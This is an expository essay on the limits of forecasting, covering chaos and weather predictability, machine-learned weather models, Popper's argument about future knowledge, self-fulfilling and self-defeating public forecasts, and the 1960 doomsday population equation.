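Suppose Ann has an atom from one of two jars and thinks each jar equally likely. Atoms from one jar have a 50% chance of decaying this week, and atoms from the other have a 10% chance. She should be 30% confident that her atom will decay this week, the average of the two chances. If she reads the label on the jar, her confidence should change to 50% or 10%, but nothing else she could learn beforehand would change it further.

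Ann's 50% is still a state of her mind, as Yudkowsky's maxim requires, but it no longer implies that she is missing a fact that a better-informed observer would have. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, note that in a universe with real chance, even the demon would forecast in probabilities, though his would be perfect. If the week ends and Ann hasn't checked the atom, she is in the same position as she was with the coin under the hand.

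Quantum chance matters little to most forecasts because it averages out. In a sample of a trillion iodine-131 atoms, about half will decay in eight days, and the number will typically be within about one part in a million of 500 billion. Small differences matter much more in systems that amplify them.

### Determined but not predictable

A system is *deterministic* if its present state and its laws fix everything it will do, but this does not guarantee that anyone can predict it. Frigg and colleagues say that Laplace's demon needs unlimited speed of calculation, the true laws, and exact knowledge of the present state to predict the future. They give him a Senior Apprentice who has the first two, but whose measurements are slightly off. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially, so her measurement errors ruin her forecasts.

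How long her forecasts last follows from a short calculation. Let δ be the error in her measurement of the starting state, and suppose that the error grows at a rate λ times its current size. After a time t it will be δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error she can tolerate, her forecast is useful until δe^(λt) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every two days, so λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and a forecaster's starting error is 1% of what she can tolerate. She can then forecast for t = (ln 100)/0.35, or about 13 days. Measuring ten times more accurately adds (ln 10)/0.35, or less than seven days, and another tenfold improvement adds the same amount. Even if her starting error were only one part in 10³⁰ of the tolerated error, she could forecast for less than seven months.

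The formula uses an average growth rate and applies only while the error is small. It sets no final limit on prediction, because she could forecast to any horizon she chose if she knew the starting state precisely enough. But quantum theory limits how precisely anyone can know a starting state. So claim B is probably true of the details of a chaotic system far enough ahead, though that may be well beyond what anyone can forecast today.

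### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some flows are harder to forecast than this. The atmosphere contains swirls of many sizes, and the small ones usually change faster. An error in the forecast of a small swirl soon spreads to swirls twice as wide, then to swirls twice as wide again, and eventually to large weather systems. The forecast horizon is the total time these steps take.

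Whether the sum is finite depends on how the wind's energy is divided among swirls of different sizes. Physicists describe this with a power law, k^(−p), where k is larger for smaller swirls. The time a swirl of width L takes to turn over is then proportional to L^((3−p)/2), and an error needs about that long to reach the next size up. If p is 3, every step takes equally long, so measuring ever smaller swirls always buys more time. If p is 5/3, each halving of the width multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Taking five days for the largest step, as a round figure, the total is

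5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

A forecaster who perfectly measured every swirl down to a thousandth of the largest one's width could already predict to within about three hours of the 13.5-day limit. Predicting beyond that limit would require having no error at all. In a lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Hakim (2025) gave p as 3 for the atmosphere's large scales and 5/3 for its middle scales, where the limit is about 14 days.

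Today's weather forecasts fail because errors in the estimated starting state are still so large that they grow directly at the scale of weather systems, as Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They cite an estimate that growth from the smallest scales would matter more only if starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size.

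### Does the two-week limit belong to the atmosphere?

Some scientists state the limit as a version of claim B. *Confronting the unpredictable*, an article from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, reported on simulations by the atmospheric scientist Falko Judt. It concluded that accurate forecasts for a particular place are impossible more than about two weeks ahead, "regardless of future prediction technologies".

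Much of the evidence for this comes from twin experiments, in which scientists run a model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how quickly the two runs diverge. The result shows how predictable the model's atmosphere is, and it applies to the real atmosphere only as far as the model resembles it. Estimates have changed as the models have changed. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early model. In more recent twin experiments, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes needed to estimate the real atmosphere's predictability.

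Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit using GraphCast, a Google model that learned to forecast from past weather records. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the recorded weather for the same days, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the average squared error ten days ahead by 86% and helped in every case. In 61 cases that they tuned over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than the untuned ones on day 33.

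Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments requires data on the weather being forecast. Voosen (2025) reported in *30-day forecast?*, published in Science, that experts urged caution. But Vonich and Hakim were arguing about what is possible. They reasoned that if tiny disturbances destroyed all large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should give a good 30-day forecast.

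The problem with this argument is that tuning may make the starting state wrong in a way that cancels GraphCast's own mistakes, rather than bringing it closer to the truth. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same tuned states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather. Tuning cut GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Small differences in GraphCast's starting state double about once a day, which over 30 days would multiply them about a billion times. Tiny adjustments therefore have enormous effects on the later forecast, and someone with only measurements would have little hope of finding the right ones.

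Vonich and Hakim followed up in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) by tuning a small part of GraphCast separately for each forecast, without changing the starting state. Over 36 dates, this cut the error across ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from tuning the starting state and 80% from tuning both. An improvement from tuning the starting state therefore doesn't show that the original state caused the error. They say that possible overfitting, where the tuning matches one particular run of weather and not how weather works, "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result.

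When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to the starting state only if they improved both models' forecasts, the changes still reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Part of the gain probably came from a better picture of the atmosphere, though the two models may share some mistakes.

Machine-learned models are also poor at reproducing the process behind Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig ran six of them from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the atmosphere. In a conventional physics-based model, such differences grow fast around storms and heavy rain and reach the largest weather patterns in about two weeks. None of the six reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some cases it depended on the type of computer chip.

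Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather in 24-hour steps forecasts well for 9.3 days and shows no rapid growth of tiny errors. The version with one-hour steps shows something like that growth, but forecasts well for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose true equations they knew. A model trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables forecast them much better than one trained on everything. In the model trained on the sparser records, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

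So a model can make a system look far less chaotic than it is and still forecast it well. This weakens any argument that the atmosphere is only mildly chaotic because GraphCast behaves that way. Some finite limit on detailed weather forecasts still seems likely, but the two-week figure is less certain, because it came from models and has changed as the models have.

Claims about what weather forecasters can never do have been wrong before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but today's models were trained on about 40 years. The estimate applied only to the method of finding a past day very like today and predicting that the same weather will follow.

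### Errors in the equations

The Senior Apprentice knew the true laws, which real forecasters seldom do. Frigg and colleagues therefore add a Freshman Apprentice, whose equations are slightly wrong, and ask both apprentices to forecast the density of fish in a pond. If r is this week's density, as a share of the most the pond can hold, the Freshman predicts a density of 4r(1 − r) next week. The true law contains an extra term so small that his one-week forecasts are never wrong by more than 0.005.

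Neither apprentice knows the exact starting density, so each follows 1,024 possible values. Their forecasts still overlap fairly well after four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The Senior's probabilities remain as good as her measurements allow, while the Freshman is confident of densities that don't occur. Frigg and colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, and consider it worse than chaos. A forecaster can allow for chaos by giving probabilities, but those probabilities will be wrong if her equations are wrong.

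The timing roughly matches the horizon formula. Errors in the Freshman's equation double every week on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to more than half the pond's capacity in seven weeks. If his equation were ten times more accurate, he could predict a little over three weeks further ahead. Better equations therefore extend the horizon as slowly as better measurements do.

Philosophers disagree about how often small errors in a model's equations ruin a forecast faster than chaos does. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that this seems to happen in some cases, and ask how common those cases are. Part of the dispute is about *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. If a system is not structurally stable, some tiny changes will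 eventually alter the pattern, but it doesn't follow that most will, or that any will do so soon. Frigg and Smith, in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), reject the criticisms, but their own claim is conditional: if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit in principle how well it can forecast.

The critics seem right that a fish pond can't show how common the problem is, but Frigg and Smith are right to warn that a very nearly correct model can give badly wrong probabilities. The limit they describe applies to a particular model, so it supports claim A. The Senior Apprentice forecasts the same pond successfully, limited only by the uncertainty in her measurements.

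### Weather and climate

Even if the Freshman's equation were exactly right, his forecast of the density in a particular week would fail within months. He could still predict, as far ahead as he liked, how often the density would be below a given level r. For almost every starting density, the equation implies that the long-run share of weeks with a density below r is (2/π) arcsin(√r). For r = 1/4 this is exactly one third, so he can expect the pond to be less than a quarter full in about one week out of three, though he can't say whether week 100 will be one of them.

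Climate forecasts depend on a similar difference. Nobody can forecast the noon temperature in Paris on a given day five years from now, but it is easy to forecast that July will be warmer than January. Paris gets much more sunlight in July, whatever the weather was when the forecaster took her measurements. A climate forecast covers averages and how often different kinds of weather occur, which depend on conditions such as sunlight and greenhouse gases.

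Some useful questions also fall between a daily forecast and a climate forecast. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that most machine-learned models do badly beyond two weeks because they learn to predict fine detail that is unpredictable that far ahead. Their model forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather. On several measures, it did better than ECMWF's physics-based system in weeks five and six.

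Errors in the equations matter more for climate forecasts than errors in the starting state. If the Freshman's equation is wrong, his one third may be wrong too, and observing the pond more closely at the start won't correct it. The conditions can also change. A climate scientist can work out how much the world would warm if people burned a given amount of coal and oil, but to say how much it will warm, she also has to forecast what people will do.

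## Predicting discoveries, and people who hear the forecast

Human behavior is hard to forecast partly because people, like the atmosphere, are complicated. But people also discover things that nobody knew before and react to forecasts they hear about themselves, which the atmosphere doesn't do. Philosophers and economists have argued from each of these facts that some predictions about society are logically impossible, however good the data and the computers. If these arguments work, claim B is true of a good deal of history.

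### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against what he called *historicism*, the view that the social sciences should predict the course of history by finding its laws or rhythms. He summarized his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He wrote that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. In a passage that the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces, Popper wrote that he had earlier shown only that historicism was a poor method, and that he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

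The logical part of the argument is its second premise. Suppose a chemist works out on Monday that her colleague will discover on Friday that a certain compound cures malaria. Nobody can discover something false, so if she knows that he will discover this, she already knows that the compound cures malaria and has made the discovery herself on Monday.

Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it in the future.

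Few people would deny the first premise, that knowledge affects history, but how much it rules out depends on the theory it is used against. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* holds that Popper's argument refutes Karl Marx's theory of history but not Oswald Spengler's, seemingly because Marx made a society's development depend on how it produces things, and so partly on what it knows. Spengler thought that every culture grows, ages and dies in much the same way. He may well have been wrong, but showing that would take evidence about cultures. The first premise is also a generalisation about what drives history, so anyone who expects it to hold in the next century is already making a broad historical forecast.

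The second premise is true of the content of a discovery, but the growth of knowledge also includes when discoveries are made and what they are useful for. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to read the sequence of human DNA within 15 years. They announced in 2003 that they had finished, apart from some stretches that were too hard to read. Nobody could have written out the sequence in 1990, but the planners foresaw roughly when people would have it and that it would help doctors find the genes behind inherited diseases.

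Popper might have answered that reading DNA was routine work by then. But a forecaster can also estimate the chance of solving a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Suppose mathematicians have been solving about a tenth of the remaining problems of a certain kind each year. If that continues, the chance that they will solve a particular one within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The forecaster doesn't need to know the solution, and she can check her calibration over many such problems. Engineers do something similar when they extrapolate the falling cost of a technology without knowing which improvements will lower it.

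Even the content of a discovery is sometimes partly predictable. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about 5.9 times that of water. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and the density Mendeleev had predicted.

The example of the wheel makes prediction look harder than it usually is, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. In 1890 anyone could describe a powered, heavier-than-air machine that could carry a person through the sky, but nearly all the work of inventing it remained. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a similar distinction in *Predicting the Future* (1998), arguing that people can foresee some general features of future science but not its substance.

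The limit on predicting a discovery applies only to people who don't already have the knowledge. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly worked out an encryption method that three academics in America published independently a few years later. Cocks could have predicted the content of their discovery in full. The limit applies to every forecaster only when no one has made the discovery before, since a forecaster who could state and justify it in full would already have made it.

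Popper also tried to prove that no predictor, however powerful, can foresee its own future. One of his arguments, from 1950, used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it would then hold. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message whenever someone asks it a mathematical question, which would make its response perfectly predictable.

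Popper's premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. A forecaster in 1930 had little chance of foreseeing how the next world war would end, because the ending depended on nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only at the end of 1938. But she could have estimated quite well how many men of 25 there would be in 1940, because those men were already 15. People also make some discoveries without looking for them. Wilhelm Röntgen was not looking for X-rays when he found them in 1895, so nobody could have put them on a list of open problems and guessed a date.

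Popper accepted much of this. In the same preface he said his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them. He thought economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. Claim B is true, almost by definition, of the full content of a first discovery. Anyone who extends it to another feature of the future has to show that this feature depends on the details of what people will discover.

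### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster who knows everything relevant may still make her forecast wrong by announcing it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic becomes heavy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would affect the economy, and that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible.

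Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which affects nothing, from a public one, which may change what happens. Write p for the published forecast and f(p) for the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is correct if

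p = f(p).

Both papers showed that at least one such p exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

Suppose a radio station announces each morning what share of drivers will take the bridge into town instead of the tunnel. The busier the station says the bridge will be, the more drivers avoid it, so that

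f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

If the station says that nobody will take the bridge, 70% of drivers take it, and if it says that everybody will, 30% do. A forecast that a share p of drivers will take the bridge is correct only if p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5, or half the drivers.

The general proof for a single share uses f(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. This difference can't be negative at p = 0, because no share is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no share is above 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

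The correct public forecast may differ from the correct private one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay at home when they think she is certain to win. In its formula, publishing a forecast p changes her chance of winning to a weighted average of one half and her original chance, with a weight of 4(p − 0.5)² on one half. Suppose her chance is 90% if nobody publishes a forecast, so a private forecast of 90% would be correct. Publishing that forecast puts a weight of 0.64 on one half and lowers her chance to about 64%, which makes the forecast wrong. If the forecaster publishes 78% instead, her chance becomes about 78%, and the forecast is correct.

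We can prove that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function f, including how far people will believe her, and that she may never learn it.

Trial and error sometimes finds the correct forecast. If the radio station starts by announcing 70% and then always announces the previous day's result, its forecasts run 70%, 42%, 53.2%, 48.7% and so on, approaching 50%. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 50% from the one before, and 0.4 times as far away. Now suppose drivers react more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p. The correct forecast is still 50%, but the same method gives 70%, 30%, 70%, 30% forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine learning. If a company keeps retraining a model on data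 that the model's own predictions have influenced, the model settles down under certain mathematical conditions, including that people react weakly enough to the predictions.

There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since they rush to withdraw their money if they expect others to. If all the depositors are trackers and fully believe the forecaster, she can say "everyone will withdraw" or "nobody will withdraw", and whichever she announces will come true, so she chooses the outcome as well as predicting it. Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public forecast is possible in a group of trackers even when a correct private one is not, as long as they believe the forecaster.

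When people's response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no correct public forecast. Suppose the city closes a lane of the bridge whenever the station announces a share above 50%. As a result, 80% of drivers take the bridge after any announcement up to 50%, but only 20% after any higher one. Every announcement is then wrong, because only 80% or 20% could match what drivers do, but announcing 80% produces 20% and announcing 20% produces 80%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, concluded that even in economies that are otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

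*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) claimed to refute Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. John Barrow also objected, arguing in a letter to Times Higher Education that the theorem doesn't apply to discrete things such as choices. He is right about one person choosing between two options, because there is nothing halfway between them. The objection matters much less for a crowd. If a million drivers each switch to the tunnel at a slightly different announced share, the outcome moves in steps of one millionth, and some announcement will be correct to within one millionth.

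### A box that does the opposite

The single choice that worried Barrow is easy to build into a machine. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. The box is simple and can be completely deterministic. Even if Ella knows exactly how it works and has all the computing power she wants, every prediction she enters will be wrong unless the box breaks.

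Rummens and Cuypers put the difficulty into equations. Write P for the prediction and A for what the box does, each either 0 or 1. Ella's task is to make P = A, but the box is built so that A = not-P. She would therefore need P = not-P, which has no solution. A faster computer or more facts about the box wouldn't help. If Ella enters 0 whenever she can't find a solution, everyone, including Ella, can work out that the box will do 1. But if she entered 1 instead, the box would do 0.

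Suppose Frank stands beside her, sees the forecast she enters, and writes his own in a notebook. He is right every time, although he knows no more about the box than she does. The flash is unpredictable only for a forecaster who has to enter her forecast into the box, so claim B is false for the flash.

Rummens and Cuypers make the same comparison with an imaginary observer outside the universe. The past fixes both Ella's prediction and the action of the box, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. The past does not fix the outside observer's prediction, so it can always match the action. Frank is inside the universe, and his notebook has a tiny physical effect on the box, but he can ignore that effect, just as an astronomer can ignore the gravitational pull that her own calculations exert on Jupiter.

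Even a secret forecast may fail if its subject can work it out. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a man who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he takes. The man has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies. If it implies that he will choose tea, he can choose coffee. Scriven concluded that the predictor cannot make a true prediction, even in private.

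Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven failed to distinguish what information implies about the man's choice from what this predictor can deduce about it. In a deterministic universe, complete information about the past implies what the man will choose, but the predictor can't deduce it because the man reacts to whatever she deduces.

Scriven's own conditions also allow other predictors to succeed. The man needs to know what the predictor knows, so a predictor who has a fact the man doesn't know about may succeed. The man also can't defeat every predictor at once. If he has two options and two predictors name different ones, one of them must be right. Scriven conceded that a man can defeat at most one fewer predictor than he has options.

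The man could instead let a random device choose among n equally likely options, which would give a predictor a 1/n chance of naming the right one. If the device uses quantum events, perhaps no possible forecaster could do better. But that limit would come from the physics of the device, and would be the same even if the man didn't want to surprise anyone.

Ismael uses the box to argue against Laplace's perfect intelligence. If the universe is deterministic and some being inside it knew the whole past, that being should be able to predict what the box will do, yet its prediction would fail. She argues that no being inside the universe could have enough information. Nothing travels faster than light, so something that will reach the box in a minute may now be up to 18 million kilometres away, where nobody beside the box can yet have detected it. To be certain of the next flash, Ella would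 have to know that nothing is on its way to interfere. This rules out certainty but barely affects ordinary forecasts, because such interference with a box on a table is very unlikely.

The effect of the forecast itself is often a more serious problem. Ismael thinks this effect is almost negligible for predictions of tides or cosmic events but extremely disruptive in social life, where people act on what they think others expect of them. An election forecast can change who votes, and investors trade on one another's predictions. In many of these cases the forecaster could avoid this problem by sealing her forecast and comparing it with the result afterwards. But then she couldn't warn anyone, which may have been her reason for making the forecast.

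A forecaster who has to publish can still match outcomes on average, to within a small error, by choosing her forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that this is possible however abruptly the outcomes respond to the forecasts. Suppose the box accepts probabilities, and flashes red if Ella gives red a chance below 50% and green otherwise. Every number she could enter is wrong, but she could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. Red would then flash about half the time, and she would look well calibrated to anyone who treated the two numbers as the same.

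Perdomo also showed that forecasts can be calibrated in this way yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. Ella's Brier score would be about 0.25, the same as Ann's score for coins she hadn't seen. Frank, who can see which number Ella enters, would score 0.

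## What it shows when a growth equation reaches infinity

A traffic forecast can fail because drivers react to it, but some growth equations break down without anyone reacting to them. As a certain date approaches, their values rise without limit, and after that date the equations give no sensible value. Mathematicians call such a date a *finite-time singularity*. It is a property of the equation, and it does not imply claim B, that nobody could predict what happens after that date.

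### Growth that becomes infinite by a date

A quantity N that grows at a fixed percentage rate r obeys the equation dN/dt = rN, where dN/dt is how fast N increases. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. At 1% a year, N doubles about every 70 years. It eventually becomes enormous but is finite on every date, so exponential growth never reaches a singularity.

Now suppose that the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to N. If N doubles, it also starts growing twice as fast in percentage terms, so

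dN/dt = kN².

The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N, whose rate of change is −(1/N²) · dN/dt, or −k. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and it must reach zero on some date T. Before then 1/N = k(T − t), which gives

N = 1/(k(T − t)).

At T the formula divides by zero and N is infinite. After T it gives negative numbers, which mean nothing for a population.

N doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 100 years left, the next three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100. Lorenz derived his finite horizon for weather prediction from a similar sum.

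If dN/dt = cN^(1+φ), N becomes infinite in a finite time for any φ above zero, not only when N is squared (φ = 1). Suppose N starts at 1 and grows at 2% a year at first. The singularity is then 1/(0.02φ) years away, which is 100 years if φ is 0.5 and 500 years if φ is 0.1. If φ is zero, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. Yet after ten years N has grown by 23.5% with φ at 0.5 and by 22.1% with φ at zero. A forecaster with ten years of rough data could hardly tell whether the curve reaches infinity at year 100 or never.

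### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then be better at overcoming natural hazards, so its percentage growth rate would rise with its size.

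They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted them best. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Because 0.99 is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the solution of dN/dt = kN². The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls on Friday 13 November 2026, and the authors gave it a margin of 5.5 years either way.

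The date has now passed. In *Doomsday Friday*, a post published that day, Pielke (2026) compared the equation with the United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion people. The last column below gives the growth rate the equation requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
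| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For three decades the world had more people than the equation predicted. Umpleby's 1987 note in Science was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead in 1994. Population fell below the equation's figure at about that time and stayed below it.

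The growth rate, which the equation required to keep rising, had begun to fall much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts its peak at about 2.3% in 1963, while the United Nations' *The World at Six Billion* gives a peak average of 2.04% for the late 1960s. By the end of the century it was around 1.3%, and for 2026 it is 0.83%, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). A forecaster who checked the growth rate could have seen the trouble some 20 years before it showed in the total in the 1990s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

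### Why the equation failed and the demographers did not

The equation's only input was the total number of people, so it could not distinguish growth caused by more births from growth caused by fewer deaths. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had grown because better sanitation, nutrition and medicine kept more children alive. That source of growth runs out, since death rates can only fall so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive. Women also gained access to education, paid work and contraception. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

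Demographers count people by age, apply a death rate to each age group, and add the births they expect from women of childbearing age. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for 2000. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compares this with an estimate of 6.06 billion made in 1998, so the projection was about 4% too high. The doomsday equation was about 14% too high for the same year.

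SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the equation did better than most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s. It may have done better than some of them, but the United Nations was more accurate for 1980. Its 1968 revision projected 4.46 billion people, according to Our World in Data, while the equation gave 3.97 billion. The actual figure was 4.44 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair because the United Nations had eight more years of data. Keilman (1998) compared United Nations forecasts from 1951 to 1988 with what happened and found that unforeseen falls in birth rates had caused some of the error, though less of it in later forecasts.

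World population was therefore fairly predictable over the same decades in which this equation failed. The United Nations now projects that it will peak at about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s, some 60 years after 13 November 2026, the date on which the equation gives infinity. That projection may turn out wrong, but the equation's singularity did not make it harder to produce.

People could have worked out in 1960 that the equation would fail at least 17 years before the singularity. Few countries have ever recorded more than about 55 births a year per 1,000 people. Even if nobody died, a world with that birth rate would grow by 5.5% a year, and the equation requires faster growth than that from about 2009. People could have done this calculation without knowing whether the cause of the failure would be contraception, famine or something else.

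The paper's subtitle states the result as a conditional, that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two thousand years. Demographers call this a *projection*, a statement of what would follow from certain assumptions. In a forecast, the forecaster also claims that the assumptions will hold. Since the number of people cannot be infinite, the conditional implies that the growth must change before the date, and the authors used it to argue for halving the birth rate. It is unclear how seriously they meant the rest. MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never wrote about human population again after defending the article. He was so caught up in the defence that he wrote a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke.

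The date was also less certain than a margin of 5.5 years suggests. That margin is right only if the equation has the right form and only its constants are in doubt. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a singularity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the equation backwards to find when there was only one person, and got 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They remarked that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. Extending the equation forwards calls for the same caution, because the assumption that better cooperation means more children later stopped holding.

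### Three images from physics

People who call a technological change a singularity often compare it to a black hole. Vinge has said he did not mean that anything would become infinite. The comparison can still mislead, because a black hole may involve three different limits, and only one of them resembles what happened to the population equation.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that in the simplest case a collapsing star shrinks to a point of infinite density, where the equations stop working. This point is the singularity at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take it as a sign that the theory fails there, probably because it leaves out quantum effects. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, Hut (2017) says that physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for an inner core they do not yet understand. He compares it with an early model of the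 atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus like planets around the sun. A calculation showed that the electrons would lose energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending up infinitely close to it. Physicists responded by developing quantum theory, which describes atoms without the infinity, rather than concluding that atoms were infinite or unknowable.

Hut goes further and says that whenever a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities are sure to set in. This seems too strong. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of the space around a star contains the factor 1/(1 − R/r), which is infinite at r = R. Here r is the distance from the centre and R depends on the star's mass. By the early 1930s Georges Lemaître had shown that this infinity came only from the coordinates Schwarzschild had used to label points in space and time, much as longitude is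 undefined at the North Pole even though nothing about the Earth's surface is unusual there. Physicists could remove the infinity by changing coordinates, without any new laws. Hut also sensibly criticises forecasts of a technological singularity for extending exponential trends too far, but exponential growth never involves division by zero.

The distance R turned out to mark the *event horizon*, a boundary that no signal from inside can cross. Someone who falls in can see what is there, so the horizon only limits what outsiders can observe, which is different from what they can predict. A probe that fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would reach the singularity within about a minute of crossing the horizon, if the black hole is not rotating. Physicists on Earth can calculate that time, and their forecast would be sound as long as general relativity holds, but nobody outside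 could receive the probe's report to check it.

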